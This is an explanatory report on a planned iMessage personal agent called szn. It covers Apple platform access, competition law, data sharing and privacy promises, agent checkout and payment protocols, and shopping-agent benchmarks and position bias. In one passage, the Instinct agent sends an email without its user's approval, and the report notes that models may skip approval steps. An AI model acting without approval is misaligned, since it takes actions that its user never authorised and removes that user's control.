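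The less flattering explanation is that Apple wants to protect Siri. An agent needs access to a person's messages, files and accounts to be useful, and Apple controls that access on its devices. Alcolea argues that if agents cannot act as go-betweens on the big platforms, people will stay with the platforms. Heer notes that Siri has long been able to send and read texts, and says Apple will surely exempt it from the permission requests other apps must make. A rival whose requests come with a row of red buttons would struggle to compete with an assistant already built into the system.

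Apple's conduct in 2026 does not fit this explanation very well. It approved Poke, which competes with Siri, and had not publicly acted against ChatGPT's dots by early December. Max Weinbach, a technology analyst whom Tsai quotes, thought the November controls arguably made the Mac friendlier to agents.

A simpler possible motive is money. Agents on relays avoid the fee that Poke's maker pays, so Apple would have a reason to push them to the official channel even if it did not care about Siri's position. Nothing Apple has published shows that the fee influences its decisions.

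Heer takes both privacy and competition seriously, which seems the most sensible reading. Heer would not trust Meta's agent on a Mac and accepts that badly controlled agents are collecting people's data. Heer does not believe that Apple is tightening Full Disk Access to preserve Siri's dominance, but a rule can harm competitors even if that is not its purpose. Heer suspects that Siri would not have stayed poor for a decade if it had faced real rivals on Apple's devices, and worries that large platform owners will use privacy and security arguments to limit competition. Heer wants lawmakers, rather than companies with their own products to sell, to set the limits on what software may do with people's data.

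### What competition law adds

The European Union has gone furthest in this direction. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets special duties for "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. *It's not just Apple* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported in June that the EU had told Apple to let outside AI providers offer functions on the iPhone similar to those of its new Siri AI. Apple said it could not reach a compromise with the regulators and held Siri AI back from the EU. The rule had therefore left European users without Siri AI, and no other company had yet been able to give them an equivalent.

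Lovejoy reported that the EU made a similar demand of Meta, requiring WhatsApp to allow competing AIs. This is the closer parallel to szn because it concerns a messaging service whose owner has its own AI assistant. Meta had changed its business terms to keep general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp, and in December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into the change.

szn would still have trouble using either case against Apple. The DMA's duties apply to the particular services that the Commission designates. It designated the iPhone's operating system in 2023, but in February 2024 it decided not to designate iMessage. A demand that Apple open features of the iPhone to outside assistants therefore does not automatically include a right to send iMessages from a Mac in a data centre. The WhatsApp case is a weaker precedent than it first appears, too, because Apple can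 point to Poke and say that agents already have an official way in. That answer would lose force if Apple turned szn down without a good reason, or set fees that small companies could not pay.

American law might also help. The US Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024 for monopolising the smartphone market. In its complaint, the department says Apple blocked an outside developer, apparently Beeper, from improving messaging between iPhones and Android phones. The pending lawsuit could make Apple more cautious about a very public ban, but it gives szn no right of access. Lindy lost its account in half a day, and a case of this size takes years, so szn could be banned long before a ruling.

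### What a block would probably look like

If szn uses a relay, it will probably lose some accounts, especially if it grows quickly or starts conversations with many vendors. Apple is less likely to shut down the whole service deliberately while it leaves the big suppliers alone. If szn shared a supplier with OpenAI, a move against that supplier would also cut off ChatGPT subscribers' dots, and Apple could expect a public fight with a company much larger than szn. If szn ran its own Macs, Apple could remove it without affecting anyone else.

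One commenter on Chert's announcement suggested that Apple could go beyond banning accounts by forbidding a company, as a legal entity, from using iMessage and suing if it continued under new accounts. There is no sign that Apple has tried this against a relay service.

If Apple blocked szn, customers would first notice that their assistant had stopped answering. Lindy and Chert both switch to SMS when iMessage fails, and szn could do the same from each assistant's phone number. But if one supplier provided both the number and the iMessage account, szn could lose both at once in a dispute with that supplier. Customers would then have to use email or the app that Gupta has promised for later.

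## Access to Notes, location and files, and the privacy promises

An agent that orders coffee filters for an office needs the office's address. For bigger errands, it may need a guest list, a lease or the user's current location. People can provide this data by sharing single items, connecting an account or giving the agent access to a whole device.

Sharing single items is the narrowest of these. The user invites the agent to one note or folder, as they would invite another person, and the agent gets access to nothing else.

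Connecting an account shares more data. The user signs in with Google, for example, and approves a list of permissions. Google then issues the agent's software a code that works until someone revokes it. Linking Google Workspace to Instinct, a personal agent that works over several messaging apps, gives it access to the user's calendar, Gmail, Drive, documents, spreadsheets, slides and tasks, according to Instinct's *Privacy Policy*.

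Full Disk Access on a Mac, the permission behind the Muse dispute, is the broadest of all because it lets an app read files from many programs at once.

The September coverage refers to shared notes, which suggests item sharing. In the Chinese wording in 凤凰网, "shared by the user" could also cover location and files.

Apple's restrictions also suggest that item sharing is the most likely design. Apple has traditionally not let outside services connect to Notes or to people's locations in Find My the way they can connect to Google. szn starts without an app, so it cannot read them on the user's iPhone. It could sign in as the user with their Apple Account password and a verification code, but a company that advertises privacy would struggle to justify asking for these. The conclusion is still an inference from a few words of news coverage and from what Apple makes possible.

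### How Apple's sharing works

To share a note, the owner taps the share button, chooses to collaborate rather than send a copy, and decides whether the other person can edit or only view. The invitation goes to a phone number or email address, and the recipient opens it with an Apple Account. An szn assistant could accept an invitation if the company had set up an Apple Account for it. iCloud Drive folders are shared in much the same way. In Find My, people can share their location for an hour, until the end of the day or indefinitely.

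| What the user shares | What the recipient sees | How the user stops |
|---|---|---|
| A note, or a folder of notes | The text and attachments, later changes, and who else takes part; in a folder, also notes added later | Removes the person, or stops sharing the note or folder |
| A file or folder in iCloud Drive | The current contents, including files that people add to the folder later | Removes the person, or stops sharing |
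| Location in Find My | The user's current position on a map | Stops sharing with that person |

Revoking access to a note removes it from the recipient's Apple Account, but if szn's software has already copied the text to its own server, the copy stays there and Apple can't find it. Software could also build up a location history, which Find My doesn't show to friends, by checking someone's position every few minutes.

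Sharing can also weaken encryption. Advanced Data Protection, Apple's optional stronger encryption for iCloud, covers shared notes and folders only if every participant has turned it on. If it were off for the assistant's account, Apple could decrypt the shared note, and szn's company could read it as well.

If szn relies on item sharing, it would see everything in the notes and folders that a user invites it to, but not the user's other notes, photos, passwords or conversations with friends. Friends' locations would stay hidden too, because friends have shared them with the user and not with szn. An agent signed in as the user could see all of this. Users will also type a good deal of private information into their thread with szn, and Apple's sharing settings do not affect that.

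Find My would probably be the hardest of these services to connect, because Apple gives outside software no public way to read the location that one person shares with another. szn's company would probably have to run a Mac or iPhone signed in as the assistant and read the location there.

### What "dedicated model" could mean

Gupta promises each customer a dedicated model. Whether this protects customers' privacy depends on what the company keeps separate for each of them, which could be the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) or something much smaller.

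The costs in the table are rough estimates for a model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes and fill two large AI chips. The estimates assume a chip rents for $2 an hour and storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month.

| Possible meaning | What it keeps apart | Rough cost per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | Whatever the model learns from the customer | About $3 a month to store; about $2,900 a month to keep ready on its own chips |
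| Small personal add-on to a common model | Whatever the add-on learns; the common model stays the same | About a cent a month to store, plus the cost of training it |
| Separate running copy of a common model | The customer's text while the model is processing it | About $2,900 a month if it runs all the time |
| Separate memory | Saved notes and past conversations | Usually cents a month |

The company could save money by loading a customer's model only when a message arrives, but the customer would have to wait for 140 gigabytes to load onto the chips.

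An add-on is much cheaper because it is small. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The add-on for the whole model takes up roughly half a gigabyte. Many customers can share the same chips, and the software applies the right add-on to each request.

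Separate weights and personal add-ons are both hard to reconcile with Gupta's promise not to train on personal data, because both require training on the customer's data. Gupta may mean only that szn will not train shared models on such data. The customer's data could then still end up in a personal model, where removing a single fact is difficult. To remove one, the company might have to delete the add-on and train a new one.

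"Dedicated model" could also be a loose name for a dedicated cloud computer. Among competing products, Blake describes Meta's Muse as working from a dedicated cloud VM, a virtual machine that behaves like a separate computer inside a larger server, and says SpaceXAI's Grok Bot gives each agent a cloud computer. An agent can use such a machine to open web pages and keep files while the language model runs elsewhere and serves everyone. A small virtual machine might cost between $5 and $30 a month.

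szn is very unlikely to reserve a large model for each customer. The Information's *Personal AI App Instinct Faces Compute Crunch* reported that even Instinct, which according to Blake raised $250 million in late August, has needed more computing power. The most plausible meaning is separate memory for each customer, perhaps with a separate cloud computer. This would keep customers' data apart as long as the software always fetched the right person's records, but it would not hide anything from szn.

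### What a promise not to train covers

Gupta's promise not to train on personal data has some value, because consumer services often do train on it. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes a study that found the same practice at six leading American companies.

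The promise may also be easy to keep. If Gupta rents a model, szn will probably reach it through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's. Suppliers usually handle API data under business terms, which commonly exclude it from training. For example, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a training setting for consumers, with five-year storage for those who take part, but exempted API use.

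Anthropic presented the same update as giving users a choice, while Stanford HAI described it as training by default, with an opt-out.

Even if szn never trains on a customer's data, several other things can happen to it:

- The company can store it, and Gupta has not announced how long szn will keep anything.
- Staff can read it, for example when an order fails and someone has to find out why.
- The software can log it. Companies often keep logs separately from conversations and delete them on a different schedule. OneSignal's *AI data practices* is unusually open about this. OneSignal, which sells messaging tools to businesses, deletes AI conversations after 30 days or on request, but keeps evaluation logs for 90 days and cannot delete individual ones.
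- An outside model supplier can process it. Each request would then carry the relevant notes to the supplier, which may keep its own records. Customers can sometimes prevent this, and OneSignal says that Google's logging of its prompts and outputs is off.

Storing data is a risk even if the company keeps its privacy promises. Sataua (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that Paul Walsh, the security expert who criticised ChatGPT's Mac plugin, warned of a "side door" around encryption. Hackers, insiders or the authorities who cannot get a message from Apple could go after a copy on another company's servers. ChatGPT's plugin limits this risk by working locally by default, but szn starts without software on its customers' devices and has to keep what it remembers on servers.

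The term "personal data" is also ambiguous. Records of how an agent completed a purchase, or where it got stuck, are valuable for improving it. A company could remove the names from these records, stop treating them as personal, and train on them while believing it had kept its promise.

### The complaints about Instinct

Instinct is the closest comparison to szn, because people have used it and its privacy terms are public. In August 2026, critics objected that disconnecting a Gmail account did not delete the emails Instinct had already stored. Bhatia (2026) found Instinct very useful but repeated the objection in October in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, citing several reports that users must request deletion through its dashboard.

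Instinct states its position most clearly in its privacy policy, which it revised on 26 August. It does not answer its critics there, and it may have revised the policy for other reasons, but the terms support the critics' main point. Revoking access to Google Workspace and requesting deletion of the data already collected are separate steps. Instinct also says users can delete the data by deleting their account.

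Instinct may have good reason to keep some data after a user disconnects, since the agent may be in the middle of a task and the user may want to reconnect. But many people will assume that disconnecting also deletes their data. Instinct could avoid the misunderstanding by asking users whether to delete it when they disconnect.

Instinct promises less about training than Gupta does. It trains on what users give it unless they opt out. Opting out affects only future data, so Instinct can keep using models it trained earlier, and it may still train on material flagged for a safety review. If szn has a similar exception, Gupta's promise is weaker than it sounds.

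Instinct does not train on data from the Google connection, and it allows outside model suppliers to process this data only to provide the service and for a few other purposes such as security. It links these limits to Google's rules for companies that receive Google users' data. So Instinct may train on an email that a user pastes into the chat, unless the user has opted out, but not on the same email when it reads it in Gmail.

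szn's customers might not have this extra protection. If szn joins a note as an ordinary participant, Apple's systems treat it like a friend of the user, and there is probably no agreement with Apple on what szn's company may do with the text. Item sharing would expose much less than Instinct's Google connection, but what it did expose would depend more heavily on Gupta's own promises.

Bhatia also describes how Instinct sent a reply to a company's PR representative without approval, while Bhatia was still drafting it. The email did no real harm, but an agent that can read a mailbox and send email from it can easily reveal something by accident. szn's separate mailbox should reduce this risk, because szn could reveal only what it had received itself.

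### A friend's address in a shared note

A user's own consent does not settle what happens to other people's data. Suppose a user keeps a note of friends' addresses and birthdays, shares it with szn and asks it to send flowers to one of them, Lena. szn might handle the request like this:

1. The assistant's Apple Account receives the whole note, with everyone's entries.
2. The software puts the text into a request to the model, which may run on an outside supplier's servers.
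3. szn saves Lena's address in the user's memory for next year.
4. szn enters the address on a florist's website, and the florist sends a confirmation to the assistant's mailbox.

Lena's address could now be in the assistant's Apple Account, the supplier's logs, szn's memory, the florist's records and the mailbox. Removing szn from the note would affect only the copy in the Apple Account, and the promise not to train would not delete any of the copies.

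szn receives the whole list of addresses, including those of people who are getting no flowers, and the note may also include the fact that Lena has just come out of hospital. People often give a florist a friend's address for one delivery, and few friends would object, but that shares much less information.

Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, told Sataua that calling ChatGPT's plugin spyware was "a little too strong", since users have to switch it on themselves. The same defence would apply to a customer who shares a note with szn, but not to Lena, who didn't switch anything on.

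European data protection law exempts people who handle data for purely personal purposes, so the user would probably not be breaking it. szn's company would not be exempt and would need a legal basis for keeping Lena's address. Lena could ask to see the data and often have it deleted, though she is unlikely to write to a company she has never heard of.

The user can avoid most of the problem by texting szn the one address it needs. The company could help by deleting the address after the delivery and by storing szn's memory of each customer separately. If ten customers all knew Lena, a shared database would let the company combine what szn learned from each of them into a profile of her.

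### How outsiders could check the promises

An auditor would need more precise claims to test than Gupta has made so far. These documents would help most:

- A privacy policy that defines personal data and training, lists any exceptions and gives a storage period for each kind of data, including logs and backups.
- A list of the outside companies that handle customers' data, with the limits that szn's contracts place on them. It should include the model supplier and any relay operator.
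- A technical description of the dedicated model that explains what each customer has separately and what all customers share.
- Rules on which employees may read conversations, and a record of each time they do.
- A SOC 2 Type II report, for which an independent auditor tests over several months whether a company follows its own security and privacy procedures.

A service planned for October could hardly have a SOC 2 Type II report covering several months of public operation by early December. Such a report also covers only the procedures the company submits for testing, so it might not address training.

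Apple offers stronger evidence for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that process some Apple Intelligence requests. It publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect, and an iPhone sends data only to servers it can verify are running a published version. szn could adopt parts of this design, but Apple's servers discard the data after each request, while a personal agent has to retain information between requests, including its correspondence with vendors.

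Customers could test deletion themselves by sharing a note that contains an invented locker number, having szn use it, then removing szn from the note and requesting deletion. A week later, they could ask szn for the number. If it answered correctly, it would have kept a copy. If it could not answer, the number might still be in a log or backup that the model cannot reach.

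## How an agent browses and pays, and how often it succeeds

A customer might text szn that the dishwasher won't drain and ask for a replacement pump for under $90. Gupta has not disclosed how szn browses or pays, so the steps below are the usual ones for a browser agent, which reads, clicks and types on websites built for people.

### Finding the right pump

The request leaves out the most important fact, the dishwasher's model number. Many dishwashers have one pump that drains the water and another that circulates it, and each part fits only certain models. A good agent would ask for a photo of the label inside the door, read the model number and look up the matching part number. An agent that doesn't ask can order the wrong pump even if it does everything else correctly.

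The agent then opens shops' websites in a browser. Its software can show the language model a page in two ways:

- As text, with a numbered list of the links, buttons and fields. The model answers with something like "click item 14".
- As a screenshot. The model answers with the position on the screen to click.

Text takes less computation to process than images and is more exact, but it leaves out anything that appears only in a picture, such as a part number stamped on a pump. Many agents use both.

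Comet is a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. It runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary of a case about Comet. Any agent of this type needs a new view of the page after it acts, because a click may have opened a pop-up, changed the price or done nothing.

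Say the search turns up three offers:

- A generic pump for $64, which according to the listing "fits most models".
- The manufacturer's own part for $79, with free shipping and the right part number.
- The same part from another shop for $84, plus $9 for shipping.

The last one is too expensive at $93. The generic pump is the cheapest, but its listing doesn't include the customer's dishwasher. The agent should pick the $79 part, which comes to $85.32 with 8% sales tax.

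### The basket, the account and the confirmation step

After adding the pump to the basket, the agent should open the basket and read it. If the shop has added a protection plan for $6.99, the total is now over $90, even though the agent clicked the right button.

Many shops let people check out as guests. At these shops, szn could enter the customer's name and delivery address but use its own email address, so the receipt would go to szn's mailbox. If a shop requires an account, szn could open a new one or sign in to the customer's existing one with the customer's password.

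A careful design keeps the password away from the language model. The model requests a sign-in, and separate software fills in the password from encrypted storage. Meta describes a similar design for Muse, which it says "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Both statements could be true, because Meta's systems can store a password that the model never receives.

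The best time to ask the customer to confirm is after the shop has calculated tax and shipping and before the agent places the order. Any earlier, the final price may still change. The message should give the part number, the dishwasher model it fits, the shop, the total, the delivery date and the return terms. If any of these changes after the customer approves, the agent should ask again.

The software around the model should enforce the approval step. A model instructed to get approval first will usually do so, but it may occasionally skip the step or treat an unclear reply as approval. Software that withholds the payment details until the customer approves does not rely on the model to follow the instruction, but it still needs an unambiguous way for the customer to approve.

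After paying, the agent looks for an order number on the page and a matching email, and compares the amount charged with the amount approved. If the page freezes after the agent clicks to pay, the agent should check the mailbox before trying again, or it may order the item twice. After these checks, it can text the receipt.

### Cards and payment tokens

When paying with a stored card, szn's software types the card number into the checkout form. This works in almost every online shop, and the shop sees an ordinary order. But nothing limits the charge to the price of, say, a $90 pump, so a mistake or theft could cost the customer much more. The bank may also interrupt the payment and ask the customer to approve it in its app.

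A single-use virtual card is a card number that an issuer creates for one purchase. szn could request one with a $90 limit, and the number would stop working once the shop had charged it. szn's company could also issue these cards on its own account and bill customers afterwards, so that shops never received a customer's real card number. The limit caps the loss but does not prevent a wrong order, such as an $85 pump for a different dishwasher.

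A payment token replaces a card number and can be limited to one merchant, amount or period. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard issue tokens and keep a record of which card each one represents. A payment with a network token can also carry a one-time code, so a thief who copied the token from a shop's records could not simply reuse it. In 2025 both networks announced versions for agents, which link a token to a particular agent and to limits the cardholder sets.

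Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Face ID Approval for Agent Purchases*, reported on 13 November that ChatGPT's agents can pay with tokenized cards once the user has approved the purchase. The feature started in dots, for eligible Pro subscribers in the United States. Face ID, Apple's face recognition, is better evidence of approval than a text message, because anyone holding an unlocked phone can type "yes". szn has no app at first, but it could text the customer a link to a web page that asks for Face ID.

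### Checkout protocols

Cards and tokens can both work on a shop's normal website. A checkout protocol replaces the website with structured messages between the agent's software and the shop's, so the agent no longer has to find the right button.

OpenAI announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which it developed with the payments company Stripe, in September 2025. In its original form, an order for the pump would go like this:

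1. The agent's software sends the shop the part number and the delivery address.
2. The shop returns the price, tax, shipping options and total.
3. The customer approves the total in the chat.
4. The agent's software sends a payment token that works only at this shop, up to a set amount and for a short time.
5. The shop accepts or declines the order, charges the token and confirms.

The shop remains the seller and deals with delivery and returns, as it would for any other order.

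Google and the e-commerce platform Shopify introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026. It covers the purchase from finding products to tracking the delivery. The shop publishes a file listing what its system can do, such as applying discount codes, and the agent uses the functions that both support. Payment is a separate component, so shops and agents can choose among several methods.

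The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, deals most directly with consent. It relies on digitally signed documents called mandates. The customer's device signs each mandate with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the document since. If the customer is present, the shop fixes the contents and price of the basket, and the customer signs that exact basket. To let the agent buy later without asking, the customer signs limits in advance, such as a specific part number, a maximum price of $90 and a Friday deadline. The bank and the card network receive another mandate, which shows that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

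The methods differ mainly in how much they tell the shop about what the customer agreed to.

| Method | What the shop receives | What it proves about the customer's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Stored card | An ordinary card number | Only that the buyer had the card details, unless the bank checks with the cardholder |
| Single-use virtual card | A card number that looks ordinary | That an issuer approved the payment; the shop normally cannot see the customer's limits |
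| Network token | A token, usually with a one-time code | That the network accepts the token; with an agent version, also that the cardholder authorised the agent within certain limits |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A structured order and a limited token | That the token covers this shop and amount; for the customer's approval of the pump, the shop relies on the agent's company |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | A structured order and a payment by some agreed method | Whatever that payment method proves; it can carry signed mandates |
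| Agent Payments Protocol | A mandate with the customer's signature | That the customer's key signed this basket, or limits that cover it |

A signature mainly helps settle later disputes about who agreed to what. It does not prove that the customer read the basket or that the pump fits.

A protocol works only at shops that have adopted it, and a small dealer in dishwasher parts may have adopted none. Alliances in this market also change quickly. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* said that OpenAI's autumn 2025 partnership with Shopify appeared to be over, and described a new one between OpenAI and Amazon, announced on 27 February 2026. An agent meant to buy from any shop therefore still needs to operate ordinary websites, although some shops do not want agents on their sites.

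### Why some shops block agents

Amazon has explained its objections in the most detail. In a letter to Perplexity dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet gave customers a worse shopping experience, for instance by not offering to add a product to a delivery already being prepared. Amazon also said that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for their security, and that Comet was deliberately hiding its identity from Amazon.

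The complaint about identity is the strongest of these. A shop that cannot tell an agent from a person has trouble spotting a stolen account or a faulty program that orders the same pump forty times. The complaint about the shopping experience is weaker, because customers who want combined deliveries can stop using Comet.

Amazon also has commercial reasons to block shopping agents. A customer who sends an agent sees fewer of Amazon's ads and recommendations. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers adapt to AI agents, said in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet". Amazon has its own assistant to promote, too. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported in May that Alexa for Shopping was opening to all US customers, with or without Prime. In court, Perplexity accused Amazon of stifling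 competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins' *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026).

Amazon's partnership with OpenAI suggests that it objects more to agents it has no agreement with than to agents in general. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson similarly compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

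#### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court in California ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from shopping on Amazon while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The order never took full effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold about a week later.

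On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The hacking law applies to someone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the court held that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the court reasoned that the user accesses Amazon with the agent's help, because the browser on the user's computer fetches Amazon's pages. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges added that Amazon's reading of the law could have exposed ordinary users to criminal liability.

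The court limited its ruling to this law and to the way Comet works, and left open whether Amazon could win on other grounds. On 10 September it let the decision stand, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that, according to Constantin, relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet reaches Amazon's site, the August ruling could lose part of its factual basis. Searches up to early December 2026 found no later step in the case.

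Amazon began blocking Muse the evening before it filed the complaint, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon used a pop-up to tell customers who sent Muse to the site that access by an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

The ruling protects szn less than it protects Comet. Customers can start using szn without installing software, so its browser almost certainly runs on a server that the company owns or rents. That server would contact Amazon's servers directly, which the court found Perplexity's servers did not do. The company could still argue that the customer is the one shopping, but it would need a new ruling to be sure.

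The August decision did not order Amazon to admit any agent, so even one acting legally can be blocked by technical means. An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, but hiding gives the shop a better argument for blocking it. szn could avoid the problem by buying the pump from a parts dealer that accepts agents, though this wouldn't satisfy a customer who expected to shop on Amazon.

### How agents perform in shopping tests

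In the tests published in 2026, agents very reliably found clearly described products but often failed when the task was longer or the request was vague.

*ShopGym* (2026) comes closest to szn's announced use, because part of it took place on real shops' websites. Its researchers built simulated copies of three shops and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 matching tasks on the originals and the copies. GPT-5 succeeded in 72.7% of tasks on the real sites and 72.4% on the copies, which suggests that a good simulation can stand in for a real shop. Success on the real sites depended heavily on the task:

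| Task on the real sites | GPT-5's success rate |
|---|---|
| Find an exact product | 100% |
| Find a substitute | 88.9% |
| Browse a collection | 80.0% |
| Use filters | 66.7% |
| Complete a task with many steps | 60.4% |

The job resembles the first row if the customer already knows the pump's part number, but it is much more like the last row if the customer only knows that the dishwasher won't drain.

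Some failures are easier to notice than others. In 11.1% of GPT-5's failed runs on the real sites, the agent never added the item on the product page, and a customer would soon learn that there was no order. In another 7.8% of the failed runs, or only about 2% of all runs, the basket was wrong at the end. Other kinds of failure could also lead to a wrong purchase. A confirmation step matters most when a failure could have that result.

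*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), written by employees of the online marketplace Shopee, tests how agents handle vague requests. Its 662 tasks are based on real Amazon products and reviews. Each task splits the shopper's requirements among the request, a stored profile that the agent has to look up, and answers that the shopper gives only if the agent asks the right question. The agent must choose one product within 100 tool calls. The best of seven models chose correctly in 57.1% of tasks, and the models did worse on hidden requirements than on visible ones. The dishwasher's model number is a hidden requirement.

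Larger orders are difficult for a different reason. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), agents had to fill a whole basket within a budget and use coupons. Every task had a solution, because the researchers built each one around a valid basket they had already found. They tested 11 agents in 22 configurations, and the best configuration solved 61.2% of the 291 tasks.

Agents also make mistakes when they rely on memory. In *Shopping Companion*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) tested whether agents could remember a shopper's preferences from earlier conversations and apply them to a catalogue of more than 1.2 million real products. Even strong models such as GPT-5 succeeded less than 70% of the time. The researchers traced many failures to agents inventing preferences the shopper had never expressed, which led to further errors, and to agents not checking products carefully enough against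 the requirements.

These scores probably understate what the best agents could do by December 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and its successors are considerably stronger. Researchers also design benchmarks to be hard, and a typical customer may ask for something easier, such as reordering coffee filters. On the other hand, an agent in a simulated shop doesn't get blocked or need a real bank to approve its payment. szn's own success rate is unknown.

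### Whether agents favour the first offer

An agent can complete a purchase and still choose badly. If several shops sell the same pump, the agent's choice may depend on where each offer appears on the page.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured this with a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly changed the order, prices, ratings and labels such as "Sponsored", with 500 variations in each of eight product categories, and recorded what Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product j gets a score U and the agent picks it with probability

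P(j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)).

Being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.045 for GPT-4.1 and 0.344 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given two otherwise identical products in the same column, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the upper one exp(1.224) ≈ 3.4 times as often as the lower one. Being in the first column also strongly raised a product's score for GPT-4.1. With eight identical products, the estimates for GPT-4.1 imply a 37% chance of choosing the top-left one and a 4% chance of choosing the bottom-right one, compared with 12.5% for each if position had no effect.

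Telling the agents to ignore position did not reduce their position bias much. The bias also persisted when the agents received a plain ranked list of product data instead of a web page, so checkout protocols may not remove it. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its bias from the bottom row to the top.

The same models followed explicit instructions well, and the newest ones almost never broke a stated budget or picked the wrong colour or brand. The models were less reliable when nobody told them what mattered. GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when prices differed only slightly. This suggests that szn customers who want the cheapest suitable product should say so.

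Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found a related bias in a simulated market where businesses' agents sent proposals to customers' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, both for Mexican restaurants and for contractors. In a market like this, a repair shop could gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better price.

Newer research still finds these biases, but they are often smaller and vary a great deal between models:

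- In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a hotel in fifth place had a chance of recommendation only 3.7 percentage points lower than one in first place, on average. Most models were nearly neutral. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points.
- The agent in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. If every trial offered two products, as the study's price test did, chance alone would give 50%. With images, the agent chose almost entirely by position. The models in the study include older ones such as GPT-4o.
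- In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), which used a different task, most models had a weaker position bias than the human participants.

An undated MIT Media Lab test of 17 agents in a realistic web shop was less favourable to agents. Across more than 80,000 experiments, order, ratings, prices and psychological nudges influenced the agents far more than people. The tasks and models in these studies differ too much to tell whether agents or people are more biased in general.

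Differences in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers, likely explain some of the disagreement. Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that position affected agents' final choices mainly when this setting was lower. Agents also looked at more listings than human shoppers do, though they tended to skip the ones in the middle.

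For szn, the bias would therefore depend on which model Gupta uses and how much reasoning the company pays for. More reasoning makes each purchase slower and more expensive, so a company might save it for large orders. Shuffling the offers before the model sees them would be an easy way to keep any one shop from benefiting consistently, though it would not improve individual choices.

Sellers can also exploit agents' habits through ordinary salesmanship, without planting instructions. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI shoppers, and one round of changes significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments.

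### Why a long purchase can fail

Buying the pump might take 25 steps, counting every search, click and form field. At the 98% accuracy assumed earlier for a thirty-step purchase, with independent errors and no repairs, the chance of success is

0.98^25 ≈ 0.60.

To reach a 90% success rate under the same assumptions, the agent would need to get about 99.6% of its steps right. GPT-5's 60.4% on ShopGym's longer tasks is close to the calculated figure only by coincidence, because those tasks varied in length and had no fixed 2% error rate.

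Real agents differ from this calculation, first because they can fix their mistakes. If the agent caught and fixed half of its errors, 1% of steps would leave a lasting error, and the chance of success would rise to 0.99^25, or about 78%. If it fixed nine in ten, the chance would be about 95%. Rereading the basket before paying therefore helps more than slightly more accurate clicking.

One error can also cause others. An agent that misreads the dishwasher's model number will search for the wrong part, compare offers for it and confirm the wrong pump in the basket. Yu and colleagues found that errors cascaded in this way when agents invented a shopper's preferences. To catch the mistake, the agent would have to go back to the photo of the label, because rereading the basket would only check it against the same wrong model number.

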